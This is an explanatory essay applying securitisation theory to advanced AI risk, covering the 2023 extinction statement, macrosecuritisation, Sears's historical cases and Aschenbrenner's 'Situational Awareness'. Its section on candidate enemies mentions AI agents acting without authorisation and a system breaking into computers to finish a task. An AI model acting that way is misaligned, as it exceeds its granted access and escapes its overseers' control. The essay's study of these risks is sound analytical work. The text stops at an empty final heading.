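# How governments and AI developers frame advanced AI risk as a security threat

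## How an issue becomes a security issue

Governments and artificial intelligence (AI) developers increasingly describe the most capable AI as a danger to national security, and some describe it as a danger to humanity's survival. An official who persuades others that a technology threatens the nation can ask for secrecy, money without the usual scrutiny, or powers that a legislature would normally refuse. Scholars of international relations use the term securitisation for the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival and, with it, measures outside normal politics. They developed the theory in the 1990s and have since applied it to migration, HIV/AIDS, human trafficking, climate change, cyberattacks and, in recent years, AI.

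"AI risk" can mean at least three things, so a speaker who warns of it without saying more has not told the audience whom or what to fear. One meaning is misuse, in which people use an AI system to attack others, for instance by breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, in which the system itself acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and does harm. A third is rivalry between states, in which a foreign power might build better AI and gain a military or economic lead. A speaker can name a human or state adversary when warning of misuse or rivalry, but the only possible adversary in loss of control is the AI system itself. Fear of a rival is a reason to build AI faster, while fear of losing control is a reason to slow down.

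### Security as an act

During the Cold War, most security scholars studied military threats between states. By the late 1980s, many of them wanted the field to cover more, including pollution, poverty and the survival of minority cultures. In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Ole Wæver objected to broadening the field by adding more topics, because the additions would have no natural end and security would come to include the whole political agenda. He proposed studying instead what people do when they call something a security issue.

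Wæver borrowed the idea from the philosopher John Langshaw Austin, who pointed out that some utterances change the world as well as describe it. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) repeats two of Austin's examples, saying "I do" at a wedding and naming a ship, where the words create the marriage and give the ship its name. Calling an issue "security" works similarly. The speaker claims a right to act urgently and obtains it if others accept the claim. Wæver worked out the full theory with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Their group, the Copenhagen School, is named after the peace research institute where many of its members worked.

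Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, trace the theory to Carl Schmitt as well as to Austin. Schmitt, a German jurist, held that politics rested on telling friend from enemy, and sovereignty on the power to decide when normal law stops applying. The theory's emphasis on enemies, authority and emergency comes from him. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde modelled every other kind of security politics on that of national security. An issue far removed from the army can become a security issue, but only if somebody presents it with the same drama.

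*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lists the five elements that an analyst looks for. The securitising actor is whoever claims that a threat exists. The referent object is what the actor wants to protect, traditionally the state, though scholars now accept anything from individuals to humanity. The existential threat is the danger to that object's survival. Exceptional measures are actions that normal rules would not allow, which the actor justifies by citing the threat. The audience is the group whose acceptance the actor needs, such as a legislature, allied governments or the public.

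The Copenhagen School calls a claim that an issue is a security threat a securitising move. As Léonard and Kaunert summarise the theory, the move succeeds only when the audience accepts it. The 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, which Hansen and Nissenbaum reconstruct in detail, illustrate the difference between making such a move and succeeding. In April and May of that year, attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic until they failed, including those of the president, parliament, several news media and the two largest banks. The government had just decided to move a Soviet war memorial out of a park in central Tallinn, and protests by ethnic Russians had ended in 1,300 arrests and one death. The defence minister called the attacks "a national security situation", the foreign minister blamed Russia, and another official spoke of a kind of terrorism.

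The most important audience was NATO, whose Article 5 treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. NATO did not treat the cyber attacks as an armed attack. The Estonians could not trace them to an official Russian source, the attackers had not touched the systems that run electricity or traffic, and nobody had died from the attacks themselves. Still, NATO, the European Union and the Pentagon sent specialists, and over the following year NATO adopted a cyber defence policy and backed a new cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Hansen and Nissenbaum count this as at least a partial success.

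Scholars use different tests for how much acceptance makes a securitisation successful. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's test is whether a security argument brings an audience to "tolerate violations of rules that would otherwise have to be obeyed". Buzan and Wæver's later definition, quoted by Stritzel (2007), is less demanding. It requires a political community to share the view that something threatens a valued object, which makes it possible to call for urgent and exceptional measures, even if nobody carries them out. Hansen and Nissenbaum use institutional evidence to argue that American cyber security is a successful securitisation: a presidential commission in 1996, a prominent place in the Department of Homeland Security, and a national strategy in 2003. By that test, AI in the United States would already qualify, since Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report that the Department of Homeland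 Security and the National Security Agency have taken part in overseeing it. The first test is the strictest. Creating a commission breaks no rules, so a researcher applying that test has to identify a rule that was broken and an audience that tolerated the violation.

### Threat, risk and normal politics

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed public issues on a spectrum. At the first end, the state leaves an issue alone. In the middle, the issue is part of public policy, with government decisions and budgets. At the other end, officials stop debating it as a political question and handle it quickly, in ways that may violate legal and social rules. Hansen and Nissenbaum point out that almost no issues fall at the first end, because governments regulate nearly everything. Hansen and Nissenbaum therefore reserve it for issues that specialists settle by consensus with little attention from politicians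 or the press.

An issue can also move out of emergency treatment and into ordinary politics, a process called desecuritisation. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde called it "the optimal long-range option" because people can argue and bargain over an issue in the ordinary public sphere, while an emergency cuts both short. Desecuritisation can happen when opponents reduce tensions without settling their quarrel, as the superpowers did during détente. It can also happen when a settlement removes the cause of the fear, another threat displaces the old one, or officials stop mentioning the issue. According to Hansen and Nissenbaum, handing the issue to technicians does not count as desecuritisation, because it ends the emergency treatment but leaves the public no more able to argue about the issue than before.

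The spectrum fits some dangers badly. Governments treat climate change as more serious than an ordinary policy question but have mostly not suspended normal rules to deal with it. Olaf Corry's 2012 article *Securitisation and 'riskification'* starts from some writers' claim that risk had become the new security, with governments taking permanent exceptional measures against dangers that were only potential. It proposes a separate kind of speech act, riskification. In Narottam Gaan's restatement of the distinction, threat-based security deals with the direct causes of harm, while the politics of risk deals with the conditions that make harm possible and leads to long-term precaution.

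In *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2024) asked whether governments had securitised their preparations for a warmer climate. Their framework distinguishes between threat framing, risk framing and normal politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used it to code American texts on AI.

| | Threat framing | Risk framing | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
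| Language | A direct danger to the survival of something people value | Conditions that could lead to harm to something people can govern | A matter that people can measure, adapt and modify |
| Action called for | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and greater resilience | The greatest benefit, through trade-offs with other goods |
| What it justifies | Exceptional measures in the name of survival, such as secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautionary measures, including safety margins | Compromise with other aims |

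Suppose a minister fears that an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon. If she frames this as a threat, she names the hostile state or group that wants the weapon and asks for power to classify the research or seize the model. If she frames it as a risk, she talks about the spread of capable models and how easy it is to order genetic material, and she proposes testing models before release and checking suppliers. If she treats it as normal politics, she weighs those checks against the medical research they would delay.

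Scholars use "securitisation" in different ways, which can mislead readers. Corry kept riskification separate from securitisation so that the older concept would stay precise. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call risk framing a second logic of securitisation, so two scholars can agree on the facts about the same cautious regulation and still disagree about whether anyone has securitised anything. Corry's narrower usage is safer for judging exceptional measures, because a safety margin is not an exceptional measure. Some writers on climate also object that the two logics overlap in practice. Counting words will not separate them either, because a speaker can say "risk" throughout and still name an enemy and demand emergency powers.

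### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories said that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is short enough to test against each element of the theory.

The securitising actors were several hundred researchers, executives and other public figures. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, and the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Few held public office. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde accepted that people outside government could be securitising actors, but they thought the state had an advantage because it has historically been responsible for providing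 security and has the means to do so. The executives were unusual securitising actors because they were building the technology they warned about.

The statement explicitly presents extinction as an existential threat, but the signatories did not specify how AI would cause it. Misuse, loss of control or a war between rivals would all fit the wording. The referent object has to be humanity, although the statement does not use the word. An object on that scale makes the statement a candidate for macrosecuritisation, or securitisation above the level of the state. In its short preface, the Center mentioned journalists, policymakers and the public as audiences, and wrote that the statement was meant to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern. The text does not show whether those audiences accepted the claim.

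Readers can disagree about whether the statement calls for exceptional measures. Those who think it does can point to its comparisons. Governments have closed borders and confined people to their homes during pandemics, and they have imposed secrecy around nuclear weapons. Anyone who agrees that AI belongs in the same category has gone some way towards accepting similar measures for it. Those who disagree can reply that a priority calls for attention and money, and that setting priorities is most of ordinary politics. "Mitigating" and "risk" are also terms from risk framing, and the signatories set no deadline and named no rule that anyone should suspend.

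By contrast, an open letter published two months earlier, in March 2023, by the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, demanded a specific, urgent and exceptional measure. It called on developers to immediately stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they did not stop, it called on governments to impose a moratorium.

The wording of the May statement supports the milder reading. It includes an existential threat and a valued object, but not the call for urgent and exceptional measures that Buzan and Wæver's definition also requires. It combines the stakes of threat framing with the verbs of risk framing, so it fits no column in the table. This vagueness was probably useful, because people who disagreed about a moratorium could sign the same sentence and assume that the others meant the same thing by it.

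### Audiences, routines and experts

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde gave the audience a decisive role in the original theory but defined it only briefly, as those whom the actor tries to convince. Thierry Balzacq, in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005), argued that success depends heavily on the speaker's ability to identify with the audience's feelings, needs and interests, and on the circumstances in which the audience hears the claim. For example, people may respond differently to a warning about foreign agents in the month after an attack. Paul Roe, writing in 2008 about Britain's decision to invade Iraq, added that a public can give moral support, but only a parliament can give formal consent. A technology company that convinces newspaper readers therefore still has to convince the people who can grant its requests.

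Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's 1998 book answers the charge that the Copenhagen School ignored context. It lists three conditions that help a securitizing move succeed: the argument follows the form of a security argument, the speaker holds a position of authority, and people already regard the thing in question as dangerous, as they do hostile armies or polluted water. Some defenders of the school also warn that if circumstances explain every success, the act of speaking no longer explains anything. Neither reply gives researchers a way to find out whether a particular audience accepted a particular claim, so Balzacq's criticism stands on that point.

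Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans doubted that studying speeches was the right way to understand how an issue becomes a security issue. Their approach, which Croft calls insecuritisation theory and others call the Paris School, starts with the routine work of security professionals such as police officers, border guards and the people who run databases. An asylum seeker's fingerprints can end up in a police system without a minister declaring an emergency, and after enough such entries officials treat asylum seekers as a security problem. A scholar who studies only declarations will date this change too late or miss it. With AI, the equivalent routine measures would be export licences, visa checks on researchers or the terms of a defence contract.

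Defenders of the original theory reply that a routine often began as an emergency measure and then became permanent. The 1998 book gives the example of the Netherlands, where the word "dikes" is enough to convey urgency because people settled the argument behind it long ago. Hansen and Nissenbaum, following Iver Neumann, hold that practices are part of discourse, since some involve speech acts and the rest can't be understood outside language. These replies work well for routines that someone once argued for, but less well where the practice came first, through a purchase or a data-sharing agreement that nobody defended in public. Much recent work accepts that an issue can become a security matter through either discourse or practice, as does the definition that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use.

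Hansen and Nissenbaum proposed a correction to securitisation theory based on cyber security, where the question was who had the standing to speak. Warnings about computer networks relied on what they call hypersecuritisation, scenarios in which one failure sets off the next until banks, power grids and armies all fail together. No disaster on that scale had happened, so speakers used a historical analogy and warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". They made the scenarios believable by connecting them to small, familiar problems such as credit card fraud. Because most people could not judge the technical claims, computer scientists gained the authority to speak about the unknown.

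They call this last step technification. A speaker presents the issue as one that only experts can resolve, and the experts' aims as politically neutral. Experts can then be securitising actors while appearing apolitical, and the choice of enemies and countermeasures escapes debate. They do not think this follows from the subject's difficulty. Environmental science is difficult too, but the public has seen its evidence contested many times and has learned to see some of its experts as political actors.

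There are two replies to the argument about expert authority. The first is that cyber security is not a sector of its own. In their 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde treated the Pentagon's warnings about hacking as an attempted securitisation with no cascading effects on other issues, and so saw no need for a separate theory of cyber security. Hansen and Nissenbaum considered that judgement out of date by 2009, though more recent work still denies that cyber security is distinct enough to be a sector. The second reply is that the 1998 book already had a place for experts, since its chapter on the environment separates a scientific agenda from a political one. Neither reply refutes the argument, because it does not depend on cyber security being a sector, and it concerns expertise that conceals the politics rather than a scientific agenda that stands beside the political one.

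The same analysis applies to the extinction statement with little adjustment. In May 2023 the signatories had no catastrophe caused by AI to cite, so they compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war, and the statement persuaded people mostly through their reputations. The difference is that some of the experts the public had to trust ran companies that sold the technology and stood to gain or lose from how governments responded.

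### Whether the threat is real

Securitisation theory gives no way to tell whether a threat is real. A successful securitisation shows that the portrayal of a danger persuaded people, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress, but the danger itself may be grave or nonexistent. Hansen and Nissenbaum follow this principle even in their definitions. Buzan had described hypersecuritisation as a tendency to exaggerate threats and overreact to them, but they removed the reference to exaggeration because calling some threats exaggerated implies that others are real.

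Critics regard this as a serious weakness. An analyst using only the theory has to treat sound and false warnings alike, and can't object when people ignore a warning they should have heeded. Anatol Lieven, in *Climate Change and the Nation State* (2020), argued that governments had securitised global warming far less than the danger required, but he needed climate science to make that case because "too little securitisation" has no meaning within the theory. The preference for desecuritisation raises the same problem, because returning an issue to ordinary politics is good advice if the emergency was invented but could be ruinous if it is real.

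Scholars in the tradition do not always follow the rule. Andrej Zwitter and de Wilde, one of the theory's founders, compared the 5,312 deaths that terrorism caused worldwide in an average year between 1994 and 2004 with roughly 150,000 road deaths a year in 56 countries, and remarked that terrorism nevertheless had top priority. The comparison relies on a judgement about real danger, because it has force only if death tolls measure something that the security debate had got wrong.

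Defenders answer that political scientists have no special skill in assessing a virus or a neural network, and that a scholar who pronounces on the danger becomes another securitising actor. They would leave the assessment to people with the right training. This division of labour is hard to maintain with AI, because the people best qualified to assess the danger include many of those who claimed that AI is a threat.

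## Threats without an enemy state

Securitisation theory requires a threat to survival but not an enemy, and Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wrote about pollution as well as armies. In practice, most security claims still involve an enemy. A government that expects an invasion can tell its citizens who is coming, what they want and what might stop them, but it can't do this when it warns about loss of control over AI. The country's own companies may have built the system legally, and the harm can happen without any action by a hostile state.

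Without an enemy state, advanced AI is harder to present as a security threat. People who make this case cannot build on an old fear, such as the fear of a neighbour who has attacked before. Most of the exceptional measures that governments know how to use, including deterrence, sanctions and secrecy, work by changing what an opponent can do or wants to do. People who make this case are also asking states and companies for protection against a technology they are funding and building.

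Governments can take drastic measures against a threat without an enemy, though. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they confined people to their homes for months to stop a virus. But people were already dying, and each government could order a lockdown without the agreement of any other. Drastic measures to prevent loss of control over AI are harder to justify, because the catastrophe has not happened and a state that stops its own developers gains little protection if developers elsewhere carry on.

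### Five candidates for the enemy

When a threat involves no enemy state, speakers often present someone or something else as the enemy. Their choice affects which danger the audience hears about and what it will agree to.

A rival state is the easiest enemy to name, and for American speakers it is usually China. Naming it gives a warning about AI an opponent the audience already distrusts, and legislators and generals have the power to act on that warning. They also know what to do: restrict exports of advanced chips, guard models against theft, keep research secret and spend public money to stay ahead. But this framing shifts attention from the danger that nobody will be able to control an AI system to the danger that a rival might use one successfully. A system that escaped its makers in Shanghai would be no worse for Americans than one that escaped in San Francisco. Some of the measures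 help with both dangers. Guarding models against theft, for example, also reduces the risk of losing control, because a thief may take fewer precautions than the original developer. Building faster helps only against the rival, and it leaves less time for testing.

A speaker who warns about malicious users, such as terrorists or criminals, can also point to human intent, which police and courts have long dealt with. Developers check who their customers are, train models to refuse certain requests, and withhold the files that would let anyone run a model privately. Suppliers of genetic material screen their orders. These measures all assume that the system does what its user asks. A company could turn away every malicious user and still lose control of a model used only by its own trusted staff. The framing also encourages people to think that powerful AI is safe in the right hands, which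 doesn't follow if the system may not obey anyone.

Treating the AI system itself as the enemy comes closest to what people who fear loss of control have in mind. It would also give humanity an opponent that isn't human. The incidents of 2026 in which AI agents acted without authorisation have made such an opponent easier to imagine. However, a system could do great harm without the hatred or wish to conquer that this image suggests, for example by breaking into computers because the access helped it finish a task. The image also merges many systems, which competing companies build and run in thousands of copies, into one opponent with one plan. Audiences who know that opponent from films may laugh. Those who accept the framing will favour measures that suit the danger better than the image does: containment, constant monitoring, a reliable way to shut systems down and, at the far end, a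 ban on building them.

AI developers are existing companies with offices and directors, and they have to answer a summons. A speaker who blames them focuses on the people making the decisions, and can ask for licences, inspections, liability for damage and protection for employees who report problems. Few of these measures are exceptional. A country that licensed AI developers would be treating them roughly as it treats drug companies, so framing them as a threat may lead to normal politics. This framing is misleading where it implies that only reckless companies are dangerous. Researchers have no agreed method for guaranteeing control over a system much more capable than today's, so a careful company could also fail, and nationalising the work would not give researchers such a method. If a government closed the worst offender, its competitors would continue.

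Others blame the competition between developers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, compare the companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a forum post on nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies, uses the same image and adds that the next rung may always look tempting because the risk of any single step looks fairly low. The comparison explains how people could cause a catastrophe that none of them wants, and it supports limits that all competitors accept at the same time and can check that the others are following.

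When the threat is a race between AI companies, there is no enemy to sign an agreement with, and each company can use the others as its excuse. The race also may not exist. In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap" that favored the Soviet Union, which was actually behind. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, continued after the German project it was racing had failed. Calling AI development a race also supports trying to win it instead of agreeing to slow down.

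The enemies that are most effective at mobilising people are a poor fit for the threat of losing control of AI. Naming a rival state as the enemy attracts military support and funding, but the danger it poses is a different one. Competition between developers is probably the most accurate diagnosis of the five, but a speaker who blames it has to ask the audience to restrain its own side along with everyone else.

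### Humanity has no outsiders

A speaker can also appeal to what is at stake without naming an enemy. If everyone alive is in danger, people should not need an opponent to motivate them. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), by Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, examined claims on this scale and introduced the term macrosecuritisation. Until then, the Copenhagen School had mostly studied the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups face one another. It expected most security claims to arise there because such groups can easily construct each other as threats, while speakers who want to protect individuals or all of humanity have difficulty finding an audience.

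Buzan and Wæver argue that humanity is a weak referent object (the thing a security claim says must be protected) because it has no outside group to define itself against. A nation's members are reminded by its rivals that they belong together, and they have a government to appeal to and an army that can act for them. Without a rival, people have few occasions to notice that they belong to humanity, and no parliament can vote emergency powers on behalf of the species.

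Buzan and Wæver nevertheless thought that some security claims above the level of the state had shaped world politics, and they proposed four examples: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. During the Cold War, governments on both sides treated their local conflicts as part of the larger one and ranked them below it. If loss of control over AI gained that status, the rivalry between Washington and Beijing would rank below the danger they shared. But the Cold War and the war on terror both had human enemies. Loss of control belongs with the claims about nuclear weapons and climate change, which concerned a physical danger to everyone and had no human enemy.

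Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) argue in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that every attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has failed so far. They attribute the failures to how people think about time, not to the lack of an enemy. In their account, anyone who claims that humanity's time may be running out is also attacking the system of sovereign states, which would have to change to prevent it. Officials who work inside that system tend to "eternalise" the danger, treating it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. Uchaev and Kvartalnov trace this habit through the atomic energy talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. Officials could easily treat AI the same way, for instance by expecting to manage each new model much as they managed the last.

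People can come to fear something that has no intentions. *Exploring the scales of climate change macrosecuritization through the Greenland ice sheet* (Kristensen and Mortensgaard) describes how the ice came to seem a threat to coasts across the planet and, because it is melting, a threat to itself. Action should be easier on AI than on climate change, because only a few companies build frontier AI, while nearly everyone burns fuel. A moratorium would therefore directly restrict far fewer people than strict limits on emissions.

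### What Sears found in the historical record

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why states do so little about dangers to everyone. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed adding a third framework for security policy to "human security", which protects individuals, and "national security", which protects states. Existential security would protect humankind from dangers that people create and that could end civilisation or the species. Sears thought governments could make these dangers worse by treating them as national security problems. In a later paper, he assessed eight leading states and concluded that three of them, the United States, Russia and China, could destroy humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI. He argued that these three were the great powers.

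Nathan Sears wrote his dissertation on what he called macrosecuritisation failure, in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents an issue as a threat to humanity's existence and proposes extraordinary action, but states do not do enough to reduce the danger. In the abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argues that because no world authority can act for humanity, the great powers decide together whether such a claim succeeds. They hear two competing accounts of the danger. "Humanity securitization" presents it as a danger to everyone and calls for joint protection, while "national securitization" puts the nation's power and survival first. When the national account wins, the great powers fear "the Other" more than the common danger and do not act together. Sears thought three conditions influence which account wins: how stable the distribution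 of power between states is, how much power and interest domestic groups have in promoting one account, and what political leaders believe about threats.

Nathan Sears looked at ten issues. Haydn Belfield, who works on existential risk at Cambridge, sorts most of them by outcome in his 2023 tribute, *Nathan Sears*. The table below adds what governments did.

| Issue | Did the great powers agree to act? | What followed |
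|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | No | The talks of 1946 failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun | Yes | American and Soviet arms reductions from 1987, which also had other causes |
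| Global warming | No | A 1992 convention without binding limits on emissions |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | No | A 2017 treaty that no nuclear-armed state has joined |
| Climate emergency | No | Declarations that mostly gave governments no new powers |
| Biodiversity loss | No | A 1992 convention whose targets governments have repeatedly missed |
| Artificial intelligence | No | No binding limit between the great powers when Sears finished his work |

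Sears studied three of these closely: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards. Atomic energy is the most instructive case for AI because people inside the project warned of the danger early. Mian and Pelopidas (2022) point out that those who began the development of nuclear weapons understood that it could end in catastrophe. On 25 April 1945 Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, wrote to President Harry Truman about the nearly finished bomb and warned that such weapons might one day destroy modern civilisation. Niels Bohr and other scientists on the project wanted an agreement with the Soviet Union before an arms race began.

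In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, added punishments for violators and removed the veto, so that the Soviet Union could not block its own punishment. When he presented this version to the United Nations on 14 June, he told the delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead". Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and keep the veto. The Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific that July while the talks continued. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan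 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

All of Sears's conditions were unfavourable. The distribution of power was unstable, since one state had the bomb and others were likely to get it. In Washington, the scientists lost influence to officials who wanted to keep the American lead, and in August 1946 Congress made it illegal to share atomic secrets even with Britain. Of the leaders, Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control and Stalin seems never to have considered it, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*.

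Stalin's attitude also counts against Sears's explanation. If Stalin would have refused any plan, it would have made no difference if Washington had framed the danger differently. A simpler explanation is that the two sides disagreed about the order of the steps. The Americans would not disarm until they could inspect the Soviet Union, and the Soviets would not accept inspection while only the Americans had the bomb. Two governments that both put humanity first could have reached the same deadlock if neither trusted the other.

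*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a journal article that builds on Sears, puts more weight on timing. In 1945 people still disagreed about whether the bomb endangered humanity. By the time most people recognised the danger, states had organised their defence around nuclear weapons and could not easily give them up. Deterrence also seems to make major wars rarer while making the worst war far more destructive. People alive today get most of the benefit, while later generations bear much of the risk. If AI follows the same pattern, governments would find it easiest to act early, when the warnings are least convincing.

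Ten cases cannot establish how often a national framing causes failure. Sears had as many explanatory conditions as detailed case studies, and one of those studies had no final outcome. His findings also depend on which issues he chose. Belfield would have raised with Sears the control of anti-ballistic missiles, which Belfield regards as an excellent example of great-power cooperation. Some of the verdicts are also questionable, because deciding whether states did "enough" requires a judgement about the real danger, which securitisation theory does not provide.

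Cause and outcome are also hard to separate. If a historian infers from the great powers' agreement to act that the humanity account won, she cannot then use that account to explain the agreement. She would need minutes, letters or diaries showing that leaders changed their position because of the warning, before the agreement existed. The atomic energy case does show that a well-founded early warning from people with access to the president was not enough to bring the great powers together.

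### Aschenbrenner's essay and its critics

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay called "Situational Awareness". He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He argued that whoever owned it would have a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. He therefore wanted tight security against Chinese theft and expected the American government to take charge through what he called "the Project". He summed up his position in three propositions: governments should treat superintelligence as a national security issue, the United States has to stay ahead, and "we must not screw it up".

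Soon afterwards Gideon Futerman, a researcher on existential risk, criticised the essay using Sears's theory. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity". The word "existential" appeared seven times, and he judged that only one instance clearly concerned the danger of AI to humanity, while three referred to an "existential race" with China. These counts are weak evidence on their own, but Aschenbrenner's stated fears support Futerman's reading. Aschenbrenner worried most that China or another adversary would steal a model capable of automating AI research just before progress accelerated. He treated the rival state as the enemy and loss of control as a technical problem to solve along the way. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found the same tension between securing a nation and protecting humanity across their wider collection of texts on AI.

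Futerman's main charge was that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he described. Once officials believe that national survival depends on being first, a moratorium or a joint international project becomes almost impossible to propose. Officials make decisions in secret, and researchers who want caution lose their influence, as the atomic scientists did. Aschenbrenner hoped that a large American lead would buy time for safety work. But the government would have to treat AI as an emergency to gain the lead, then stop treating it as one to use the time. Futerman thought this unlikely, and the Manhattan Project supports his view, since it continued after Germany's bomb program had failed.

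He also warned that a nuclear power that expected American superintelligence to cancel out its deterrent would have a reason to attack before the system was ready. And he argued that Aschenbrenner had dismissed a pause too quickly, because if superintelligence is as expensive as Aschenbrenner predicted, few actors could build it, and a pause would mainly require states not to spend an enormous amount of money.

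Readers who replied to Futerman disagreed about whether Aschenbrenner's essay was a cause of securitisation. One suspected that he had written it to bring about the events it predicted. Another replied that his claims were factual, and that critics should say which of them were wrong. A third reader's view implied that the essay was a symptom of securitisation. This reader thought the government would probably step in at some point whatever anyone wrote, because AI would matter to national security before it could threaten the species.

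The third reader also pointed out that Aschenbrenner believed researchers could solve the control problem in months if they had enough of a lead. That belief makes it reasonable to prefer a lead to a difficult negotiation with China, and there is little reason to accept the rest of the plan without it. The disagreement is therefore as much about how hard AI is to control as about language, and Sears's historical cases cannot settle that technical question.

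The objection about causation is hard to answer. Futerman did not show that Aschenbrenner, who held no public office, had caused any government to change course. He argued instead that communities of experts have influenced such debates before, on issues such as the ozone hole and nuclear winter. On feasibility, he noted that governments had needed only about a year to draft and negotiate the Baruch plan. That shows how fast states can produce a proposal, but the plan failed. His comparison of the two situations is more persuasive. In 1946 the United States already had the bomb and would have had to give it up, whereas no state yet has superintelligence, so an agreement not to build it would not require any state to disarm first.

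### National measures as a step towards global ones

A government concerned only with its own country still has good reason to want limits on every country's AI, although Sears treated the two accounts of danger as competitors. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, notes that national and existential security are often intertwined in nuclear politics, and that a catastrophe for humanity would also defeat national security's aim of survival. Belfield drew much the same lesson from Sears's work.

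Biological weapons are the best historical example. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons without waiting for other states to do the same. His advisers argued largely from national interest. The United States already had nuclear weapons and gained little from biological ones, while poorer states might have found them a cheap means of mass killing. This national decision helped open the way for the global Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

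The convention had no system of inspection, and Belfield doubts that it should count as a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme in history. The Soviet case shows that a treaty based on national interest needs a way to catch states that change their minds, though it does not refute the argument for starting with national measures.

The example also supports only national measures that give something up, as Nixon's did, and that other states can follow without feeling less safe. A crash programme to get ahead encourages other states to copy it too, which makes everyone less safe. In 1946 the United States had the sort of lead that Aschenbrenner wanted for it. It offered to give up that lead in return for international control, but the offer failed partly because of the lead.

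A state could begin with mandatory testing, incident reports and security rules for its own AI laboratories, and later propose them to other states as a common standard. Officials who have learned to inspect data centres at home would know what to look for abroad. Futerman objected to framing AI as a security threat, but he accepted some of these measures, including better cyber security and limits on the spread of model files, and wanted governments to adopt them through ordinary politics. The dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could lead to shared limits, or it could only help the two countries manage their rivalry.

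### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that a successful appeal to humanity would be harmless. They credit Sears with making explicit what others who study existential risk had left vague, but they regard existential security as itself a securitising move. Somebody has to decide who counts as humanity, what endangers it and what may be done to defend it. Following Schmitt, they argue that whoever decides gains a sovereign's power. In a world of unequal states, the powerful could present their own interests as everyone's, and "a global security elite" could do the protecting. Past definitions of humanity excluded people whom the powerful classed as savages, and rulers have killed many in the name of civilisation.

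Hobson and Corry also criticise Sears for treating risks as the theory treats threats. An emergency can end when a direct threat passes, but the conditions that make a catastrophe possible may never disappear, so emergency measures against them may never end. As an example, they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis", which in their view leads to global surveillance and to policing people before they commit any crime. An equivalent regime for AI might monitor every large data centre and, as computing became cheaper, a growing number of individual researchers.

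Sears had begun to share some of these doubts. In reflections from 2020 that Belfield quotes, he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his own work had obscured differences between communities. In *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, Considine (2025) goes further and questions whether survival should be the goal of nuclear politics, since it has come to rest on the threat of total annihilation. Leaders can therefore use the promise of survival to justify weapons that endanger everyone.

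The Baruch plan shows how the worry can arise. Baruch spoke on behalf of humanity, but the Soviet Union had reason to see his terms as a way to preserve an American advantage. The United States would have kept its bombs until the new controls satisfied it, and a majority friendly to Washington would have voted on punishments without a Soviet veto. Moscow could agree that nuclear war would be a catastrophe and still refuse the plan.

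Hobson and Corry's criticism applies more strongly to measures that need a permanent watcher than to mutual restraint. If the United States and China both agreed not to train systems above a certain size, the limit would bind the most powerful actors first. It would still protect their lead, and countries without frontier developers could fairly ask who had chosen the limit. But rejecting the appeal to humanity would not spread power more evenly either, because a few companies and governments already make decisions about frontier AI for billions of people who have no say in them.

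## What United States documents and officials say

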